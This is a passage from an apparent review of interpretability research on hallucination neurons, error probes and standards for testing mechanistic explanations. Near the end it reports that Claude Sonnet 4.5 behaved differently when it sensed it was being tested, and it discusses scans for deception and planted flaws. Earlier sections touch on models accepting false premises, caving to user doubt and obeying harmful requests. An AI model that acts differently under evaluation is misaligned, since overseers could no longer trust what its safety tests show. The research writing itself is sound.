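| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The classifier was trained only on TriviaQA, so its accuracy on biomedical questions is good evidence that the signal is not specific to that dataset. The last column is harder to interpret because the right response to a question about a nonexistent medicine is to decline or object, so the classifier may only have to distinguish refusals from answers. Even random neurons did this fairly well in Mistral-7B, while the H-neurons did worse than guessing in Llama-3.1-8B.

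### Compliance and the origin of the neurons

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed a supplied text that contradicts known facts, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or obeyed a harmful request. All four kinds of compliance generally rose with the factor. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit, compliance rose over the full range by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

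Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. In their view, a model that invents an answer is complying with the user's request for one. The experiments provide some evidence for the first claim, though Gao and colleagues describe no comparison with scaling random neurons. The experiments provide less support for the second claim, because none of the four tests measures how often a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong.

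The neurons seem to predate post-training. When Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers unchanged to the base models, the classifiers still ranked wrong answers above right ones much more often than chance. For the two Mistral models on TriviaQA, the AUC was above 0.86. Post-training also changed the weights of H-neurons less than those of most other neurons. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that errors begin in pretraining. But the comparison used only finished base models, so it does not show when during pretraining the neurons became predictive, or whether they did so suddenly.

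### Poor transfer between kinds of task

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested transfer over a wider range of tasks. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a separate classifier on each of six domains and tested it on all six. The table shows the average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
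|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. All five models showed a gap, of between 0.16 and 0.29.

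Vaddi and Vaddi offer three explanations. Each domain's facts may be stored in different neurons, which behave differently when retrieval fails. Each domain may instead need its own reasoning circuits, so that errors come from different computations. Or a model's confidence may be wrong in different ways in different domains, in which case the neurons track this miscalibration rather than hallucination. They favour the first two, partly because some classifiers did worse than guessing in a new domain. In one model, the code classifier had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. They suggest that polysemantic neurons, which have several roles, could predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another.

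Answer format could also explain much of this. The "general" questions come from TriviaQA, where the model writes a name or phrase. The financial task is to label the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to say whether a program is vulnerable. A wrong label is a hallucination only in a broad sense. Legal and science questions, which transferred best to each other, are both multiple choice.

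Format can even produce results below chance. Suppose a classifier has learned only to detect the answer "yes". If 80% of the wrong answers in one domain are "yes", against 30% of the right ones, its AUROC there is

½(1 + 0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75

If the figures in another domain are 20% and 70%, the AUROC is 0.25, even though the neurons do the same thing in both domains. Comparing domains with the same format and the same balance of answers would distinguish this explanation from the other three. Some test sets also had as few as 26 questions, so individual results may be far off.

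Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons' activations in three of the models and measured the hallucination rate directly. Setting the activations to zero changed the rate by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by less than 0.1 points within a domain. Neither change was statistically significant.

### Many neurons with the same information

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA and eight gave 0.97 on biomedical questions. Cavus and colleagues say their results exceed the original ones on both datasets, but they compare their AUROC with the original accuracy. On TriviaQA, their balanced accuracy was 71%, lower than the 77% that Gao and colleagues reported for Gemma-3-4B.

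Their main contribution was to test whether the selected neurons are the only ones that could predict hallucination. Of the 22 selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. When neurons are correlated like this, an L1 penalty selects among them arbitrarily. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty, |w₁| + |w₂|, is 1 however the weight is divided, so noise in the data can determine which neuron gets it. An L2 penalty, w₁² + w₂², is 1 if one neuron has all the weight but 0.5 if the two share it equally, so it keeps both.

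As expected, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were also among the top neurons under an L2 penalty. Resampling the training data also changed the selection. On average, two selections shared only 45 to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either.

The neurons selected for biomedical questions did not overlap with those selected for NQ-Open, a dataset of web questions. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.81 on the biomedical questions. Different selected neurons are therefore poor evidence of different mechanisms, because both sets may carry the same signal, one that many neurons share.

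Two other studies compared selected neurons with random ones and found that the signal is spread across many neurons. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions. At the best layer, selected neurons predicted errors better than random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and by about 300 neurons the two did equally well. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) also found that large enough random sets were competitive on general questions. These results help explain the large advantage of H-neurons in the first table, because Gao and colleagues compared them with equally small random sets, where selection helps most.

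### Comparing the three H-neuron studies

| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, 4 to 70 billion parameters | Five, 3 to 8 billion | Two, both 4 billion |
| Tasks | Short factual questions | Six domains, several answer formats | Short factual questions |
| Counted as an error in training | Wrong in all ten replies, refusals excluded | One answer that does not match the key | No correct reply in ten, refusals included |
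| Outcome of scaling | Compliance | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
| Control for scaling | None described | Random neurons | Random neurons in the same layers |

The studies mostly agree that classifiers predicting hallucination transfer between sets of short factual questions but fail between very different tasks. The results of scaling the neurons also conflict less than they appear to, since a neuron could affect how readily a model accepts a false premise without affecting how often it gets a date wrong. The later studies do count against the original study's broader interpretation, that a few particular neurons drive hallucination.

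The intervention by Cavus and colleagues supports that interpretation less strongly than they suggest. Suppressing the H-neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to H-neurons. Their significance test compared suppression with the unmodified model, not with the random control. Accuracy also fell slightly when they doubled the H-neurons' activations, which looks more like mild damage to the model than control over hallucination. They did not check whether the intervention harmed the model's other abilities.

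Accuracy is also the wrong outcome to measure, because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 10. An intervention that results in 47 right, 30 wrong and 23 declined lowers accuracy by three points but reduces hallucinations by ten. One that results in 47 right, 43 wrong and 10 declined lowers accuracy by the same amount but increases hallucinations by three.

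### Ways to predict an error without causing it

A neuron can predict errors simply by tracking how hard or unfamiliar a question is. This is likely for the neurons Gao and colleagues selected, because they compared questions the model always got wrong with questions it always got right. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would be fairer, but they discarded the questions that produced both.

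The type of question can mislead in the same way. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four medical datasets, and one model, Meditron-7B, got 74% of the questions wrong in one dataset but under 5% in another. From their figures, ranking questions only by their dataset's error rate, without looking inside the model, would give an AUROC of 0.77, while their probe scored 0.80. Within the two large sets of exam questions, a probe for this model scored only about 0.6. For Llama-3.1-8B, knowing the dataset would give 0.67 and the probe scored 0.86, so its activations contained much more information than the type of question. Testing probes within each dataset avoids the problem.

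The neuron may instead track willingness to comply, as Gao and colleagues believe. If so, suppressing it should make a model decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. Suppressing a neuron specific to false answers should leave correct answers unchanged. To test this, researchers would need to count correct, wrong and declined answers separately and include questions whose premises are true.

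Neurons measured while the model writes its answer may also respond to the answer's style, such as its length or how rare its words are. Vankadaru et al. and Derogar Odolou et al. avoided this by measuring the neurons at the end of the prompt, before any answer existed. Another control would be to feed the model the same answer twice, once where it is true and once where it is false.

None of these controls establishes a cause without an intervention. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) has a useful design for testing neurons linked to false details in references. It suppressed the neurons, amplified them, and suppressed random sets of the same size in five trials. It also checked that the model still produced well-formed output, since a model that can no longer write a reference will produce fewer false ones. The output was well-formed at least 97% of the time in every condition.

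When Vankadaru and colleagues intervened on the selected neurons, the model's output shifted by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. Steering did not have a significantly larger effect than the controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset, although several tests had too few errors to detect a modest effect. They intervened at a single layer, so if the signal is as redundant as their random sets suggest, other neurons may have made up for the change.

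### A direction for the tendency to hallucinate

The persona vector for hallucination, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 (in separate work from the BERT experiments), avoids the choice of individual neurons. It is a direction in the whole residual stream. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method extracts such a direction automatically from a written description of a trait, by contrasting activations. In simplified form,

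v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Steering along *v* strengthens the trait, and steering against *v* suppresses it, without retraining. Researchers can therefore also use the vector to counteract a tendency that fine-tuning has introduced.

This is evidence that a model's general tendency to make things up can be controlled, but it does not explain ordinary mistakes. A model given a description of a hallucinating assistant may invent facts to match the description, while the same model without it may invent a birthday because it has no better answer. Researchers could test whether the two share a mechanism by extracting the vector from the described behaviour and using it to predict errors on neutral prompts, among questions of similar difficulty. Because the vector represents a general tendency, a high reading does not identify which claim in a long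 reply is false.

### Errors despite knowledge

In the work described so far, a wrong answer could mean that the model lacked the fact or that it failed to use it. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *HACK*, which tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each question six times and classed the knowledge as missing if the model was never right. If it was right every time, they asked again with a different prompt and looked for new errors. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

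The models made such errors on 4 to 14% of the questions they had consistently answered correctly. With realistic prompts, the figure for Llama on TriviaQA was 5.2%. Llama had consistently answered 66% of all the questions correctly and had never answered 30.6% correctly. Errors despite knowledge therefore affected about 3.4% of all questions. That is roughly one error in ten if Llama still got every question wrong that it had never answered correctly.

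Simhi and colleagues checked their classification of errors by steering attention heads towards their average activations on correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but only 5 to 7% of those it made because it lacked the knowledge, which supports the distinction. However, the first group contains only questions that the model answers correctly under a slightly different prompt, so almost any disturbance might restore some of those answers. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how many answers are restored by disturbance alone.

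Models make some of these errors with high confidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had already defined such errors as cases where the model knows the answer but gives a wrong one with certainty above a set threshold. Simhi and colleagues put their frequency at 9 to 43%, presumably as a share of errors made despite knowledge, since those errors are rarer than 14%. A common safeguard, declining to answer when certainty is low, cannot catch them. Simhi and colleagues also found that some methods that reduce hallucination on average do badly on these cases. A probe trained on them did 1 to 5% better than general methods.

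Question difficulty is a less likely explanation when a model gets a question wrong despite knowing the answer, because two models that both knew the answers rarely failed on the same questions. A probe trained on such errors under one kind of prompt worked almost as well under others, which suggests that the errors share an internal signal within each model, though not necessarily a cause.

### Which findings cover which errors

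Researchers identified H-neurons using questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten. Simhi and colleagues would mostly class these errors as missing knowledge. Errors about a text in the prompt are another kind, because the prompt contains the correct information.

| Type of error | Example | Internal findings that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Naming the maker of a medicine that does not exist | Known-entity latents and H-neurons |
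| Error despite knowledge | "Arctic fox" from a model that knows the answer | The probes and steering of Simhi and colleagues |
| Accepting a false text | Repeating a false claim about Marie Curie from the prompt | The scaling of H-neurons |
| Misreporting a text | Adding a date that the document does not contain | Partly the commit-abstain circuit, for questions the passage cannot answer |

Reducing one of the last two types can increase the other. Gao and colleagues classify answering from a text that contradicts known facts as excessive compliance. But someone who asks for a summary of that text wants the model to follow it, and an intervention that made the model rely more on its own knowledge could make the summary less accurate. Researchers could test for this by scaling the same neurons on both tasks and counting false claims about the world separately from false claims about the text.

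## Tests of a complete explanation

The H-neurons of Gao and colleagues predicted errors fairly well, but changing their activity barely affected models' error rates. An explanation can therefore pass one test and fail another, and researchers disagree about which tests a complete explanation must pass. A wrong or empty explanation can also pass any one of the common tests.

### Necessity and sufficiency

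A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If *M* is the model's score on the behaviour, Barez and colleagues define

necessity = 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(everything else ablated) / M(full model)

Reportedly, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

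The scores mean little without the circuit's size, because the whole model is always sufficient. They also need to be compared with chance. If a task has two possible answers and the full model is always right, a circuit that guesses at random has a sufficiency of 0.5.

A component can seem necessary for a particular behaviour when ablating it impairs everything the model does. Barez and colleagues therefore add a specificity score, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and control behaviours. If ablation lowers the target by 0.4 and each of four controls by 0.4, specificity is 0.2. If it lowers each control by only 0.025, specificity is 0.8.

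A component can also seem unnecessary because others do the same job. In the networks of Singh and colleagues, the strongest induction head has a sufficiency of about 0.98 but a necessity of only about 0.02, because the other seven heads could do its work.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests which components matter, but not what they compute. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what those components compute. A researcher replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the model behaves as before.

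Suppose the hypothesis is that one path in an addition circuit depends only on the last digits. On "36+59", the researcher can replace that path's activations with those from "76+19", which has the same last digits. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should still be 95. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the researcher can replace its activations with those from any input.

If the model performs about as well after all the replacements, the distinctions left out of the hypothesis have little effect on performance for those inputs. But a hypothesis that leaves out almost nothing can also pass the test. Under the hypothesis that every component depends on the whole prompt, the only equivalent input is the prompt itself, so the replacements change nothing.

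Averages can hide failures too. If the replacements turn five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though ten outputs changed. Comparing the outputs one by one would reveal the changes.

Interchange interventions test a more specific prediction. The researcher copies activations from one input into the model's run on another that the hypothesis treats as different, and predicts the new output. For example, copying the last-digit path from "37+59" into "36+59" should change the answer from 95 to 96. This test is harder to pass by accident because the model must give a specific answer it would not otherwise have given.

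### Predictions about new inputs

Another test is to ask people to predict a model's outputs on new inputs, with and without the explanation. The explanation's usefulness is the difference in their accuracy. If they are right 60% of the time without it and 75% with it, its usefulness is 0.15.

Researchers need to test an explanation on inputs that differ from the ones they used to build it. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), a critical essay in AI Frontiers, describes two explanations that failed on such inputs. In BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron shared a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers switched to another dataset. In Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. Those components did worse when the format of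 the task changed slightly, so they were at best part of the explanation.

An explanation can predict a network's outputs accurately without describing its mechanism. For example, "This network adds correctly modulo 59" predicts nearly every output of both an accurate clock network and an accurate pizza network, even though they use different algorithms. Testing a claim about the mechanism also requires predicting the effects of interventions, as the highest of the six levels of claim requires.

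### Five dimensions of evaluation

No single test covers everything, so Barez and colleagues propose judging an explanation on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of the loss recovered |
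| Stability | Does the result survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between random seeds or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Do the components cause this behaviour in particular? | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when predicting or repairing the model |

A researcher would first specify the model, the layers, the behaviour and the criteria for success, then choose baselines such as random directions, single neurons and probes. Baselines are important because autoencoders with nearly random directions score close to trained ones on several common tests. The researcher would then vary the seeds and settings, and report all five dimensions along with the failures.

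An explanation can do well on these measures and still be wrong. If every importance score is ten times too large, the scores still correlate perfectly with the true effects, so Barez and colleagues also measure the size of the error. Separately trained autoencoders can converge on the same indirect solution, so stability does not imply correctness.

Completeness depends on what the explanation is compared with. For methods that rebuild activations, the share of the loss recovered is

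(L_rebuilt − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with reconstructed activations is 2.2. If ablation raises the loss to 8.0, the score is 0.97. An ablation that raises it only to 3.0 gives a score of 0.80 for the same reconstruction. Scores from studies that use different ablations are therefore not directly comparable.

Human studies are expensive, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor who has to use it. An explanation can also be persuasive without being faithful to the model, so the other four dimensions are needed too.

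Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics could also be reasonable and that passing thresholds may have no theoretical basis. The framework therefore works better for comparing explanations than for deciding whether one is complete. It has no rule for combining the dimensions, so it does not rank a complete but unstable explanation against a stable but partial one.

### Compact proofs

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps prove something about the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

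Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any network with that architecture, this number cannot exceed that network's accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program needs.

At one extreme, a program that always returns zero is very short, but its bound is useless. At the other, a program that runs the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but it is very long and requires no understanding.

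Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

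The first shortcut uses the network's structure to reduce the number of inputs to check. In the list 10, 25, 40, 7, the largest number is 40 and the last is 7. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must get this list right if it gets a set of simpler lists right. Each simpler list keeps the same largest and last numbers and contains at most one other value from the original, such as 10, 10, 40, 7 or 25, 25, 40, 7. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Shorter proofs also use findings about what attention does.

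| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simpler treatment of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, coarser approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions are right. Running every input assumes nothing, so it needs 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes only about 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof and loses another 25 points.

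The bounds fall because a proof must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Ordinary ablation is a much less strict test. When Gross and colleagues set the part of attention that depends on position to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. This supports their account of the head, but the short proofs based on that account guarantee a much lower accuracy.

Small errors that normally cancel can also add up in the worst case. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 all have the same sign, they sum to 100, but with random signs the sum is typically about 1. Similarly, when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

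A sound proof guarantees that its bound is correct, but a low bound can result from a crude proof as well as a poor explanation. The third and fourth rows of the table differ mainly in how the proof handles sums. Suppose one term is 0 in case A and 10 in case B, and another is 10 in case A and 0 in case B. Their sum is always 10. A proof that takes the minimum of each term separately guarantees only that the sum is at least 0, because it combines case A for one term with case B for the other. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one term to the other, which doubled the guaranteed bound.

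Some evidence suggests that the bound also tracks faithfulness. One of the approximations treats the attention scores as a single pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test any causal explanation of a network, whatever method produced it. For now the main obstacle is scale. The paper's transformers had one layer, no MLP and a task with a known right answer. For a language model, researchers would also have to define formally what counts as good performance and on which texts.

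### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

One alternative is to estimate the typical case instead of proving a bound on the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, does this in *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. For ARC, explaining a trained network means estimating its loss or accuracy by reasoning from its weights, rather than by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the errors.

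The family that ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network reads the list one number at a time and updates *d* hidden values:

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

After the last of the *n* numbers, another matrix turns the hidden values into a score for each position. The network has d² + d + nd parameters.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Result of the analysis |
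|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Full explanation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full explanation |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Account of 5 of the 16 hidden neurons |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this task by hand. After the network reads x₀ and x₁, its two hidden values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first hidden value minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is x₀ − x₁. The first position therefore has the higher score exactly when its number is smaller.

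The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different coefficients in each of six regions of the input. In four regions, the correct coefficient is the larger one, so the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients would have to be equal for the network to always be right, and they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹. This gives an estimated error rate of 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

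One of ARC's two ways of scoring such estimates compares their squared error with that of sampling, for the same amount of computation. Sampling is a strong baseline. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and a million give about 0.02. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks.

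The other score, surprise accounting, decides whether an explanation is full. It counts how many bits of coincidence the explanation contains or leaves unexplained. A check that had an even chance of coming out either way costs one bit. For the smallest network, the total is

14 (signs and sizes of weights) + 4 (which coefficient is larger) + 22 (two near-equalities of 11 bits each) = 40 bits

ARC counts an explanation as full if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. That number cannot exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC has not measured it here, but thinks 40 bits plausibly matches it.

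Checking every region is acceptable for such a small network, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In a deeper network, the list of checks would contain more bits than the weights, so it would not count as an explanation. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the list, and the resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

This approach failed on a network with 432 parameters. ARC found that five hidden neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one recent number is left out. The other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and ARC did not work out how approximation errors build up. ARC did use the idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy, but finding a good algorithm for a task does not show that the trained network uses it. ARC says matching sampling on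 the trained network would be a major breakthrough.

The stopping point depends on the strictness of the standard as well as the size of the network. The modular addition network is much larger, and researchers have strong evidence for its circuit, but that evidence is not the kind of estimate ARC requires.

Researchers have made some progress on the comparison with sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the expected loss of wide networks by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs. This method was more efficient than sampling when measured in arithmetic operations, but a small share of those operations took up most of the running time. The networks also had random weights, so they had learned nothing that needed explaining. The researchers conjecture that a similar method can match any estimation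 procedure if it is also given the training history.

### Several circuits that pass the same test

Even a strict test may not single out one explanation, a problem called non-identifiability. Suppose eight attention heads contribute equally to an answer and any four of them are enough to get it right. There are 70 ways to choose four heads from eight, so 70 different circuits of the same size pass the test of sufficiency. None of them is necessary, because the other four heads are also enough. Non-identifiability occurs in the networks of Singh and colleagues, where the strongest head and the other seven are two circuits with no heads in common.

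In this example, reporting all eight heads would solve the problem. It is harder to solve when two explanations identify the same components but describe them differently. For example, the evidence on the ring of months in Mistral-7B fits both a single two-dimensional feature and several correlated one-dimensional features. Researchers would need an experiment for which the two descriptions predict different results. If the descriptions predict the same results for every possible input and intervention, no experiment on the network can distinguish them.

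One reply is that an explanation only has to be adequate for its purpose. Any of the 70 circuits would be enough to predict the model's answers on similar inputs, but someone who wants to remove the ability has to identify all eight heads, because ablating four would leave a working circuit. Compact proofs and ARC's estimates do not require a unique explanation, since two different arguments can give equally good bounds or estimates. However, anyone who relies on this reply has to state the purpose in advance, because an explanation that is adequate for predicting ordinary answers may be useless for ruling out rare dangerous ones.

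### The ambitious and pragmatic programmes

The disagreement about purpose divides the field into two programmes. Barez and colleagues describe one, ambitious interpretability, as seeking a complete, predictive account of a model's algorithms. Its supporters argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures or deception. Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, proposes starting with loose measures of progress and replacing them with stricter ones as methods improve. His examples include circuits that are necessary and sufficient under causal scrubbing with no loss of performance. He also says current tools fall far short of the coverage a complete account needs.

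In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a related goal, a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive or weaknesses that attackers could exploit. He set Anthropic a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a mature version of the scan within five to ten years. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

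In the essay, Amodei counts more than 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts. The true share is probably lower, because most of the latents in the largest autoencoder for that model were dead.

The 2027 target is not yet due. It is hard to judge, partly because nobody has a list of all the problems in a real model, so nobody can calculate what share a scan detects. Researchers can plant a problem and see whether others find it. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams found a planted flaw, some of them using interpretability tools. That is useful practice, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally.

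Google DeepMind has moved towards a more pragmatic programme. In March 2025 its researchers said they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Pragmatic researchers choose tasks on current models that stand in for future safety problems, and they use whatever method works best, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model.

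Barez and colleagues give an example from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested. This made safety tests harder to interpret. Researchers suppressed this awareness during testing by steering with a direction they had found in the model. They did not need to know how the model detects a test.

Steering might suppress the outward signs of awareness while awareness still affects behaviour, a failure that a fuller explanation might reveal. Kazei's steering towards refusal similarly changed how replies began more than whether the model answered. Success on today's stand-in tasks may also not carry over to more capable models.

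### Whether a compact explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the ambitious programme can succeed. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. If this were possible, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. They add that compression loses the unusual cases for which no simple rule works, and that the risks often lie in those cases.

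Some critics of circuit-level research compare models with the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule, and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual circuits. They also question the field's record, because one popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers set layers of the network to random values.

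The argument from size is strongest against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model and weaker against an account of one behaviour. "The model looks up each country's capital in a stored table" could correctly describe a mechanism without listing the table, even though the model needs the table to work. A full explanation could also be long but useful if computers can check it. ARC accepts this, and says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability".

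Compact proofs partly address the problem of unusual cases. A proof must count every case it does not cover as a possible error, so leaving cases out visibly lowers the bound on accuracy. The drawback is a weaker guarantee, which fell to 70% for a very simple transformer.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using renormalisation, a set of techniques from physics for describing a system at a coarse scale while tracking how much the discarded details matter. Applied to a network, these techniques might give a short explanation and a limit on the error from what it leaves out. So far the proposal is a research agenda without results. One open question is what "scale" should mean in a network, where nothing corresponds as clearly to distance or energy.

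AlgZoo is the most direct evidence on both sides. The difficulty of explaining its 432-parameter network supports the doubts of Hendrycks and Hiscott, since the network is tiny and its task is simple. However, analyzing the smaller networks produced compact explanations and better networks. For lists of three numbers, a hand-built network reached 99.99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the trained one. ARC has not shown that the larger network lacks a compact explanation. Language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC considers explaining these networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model.
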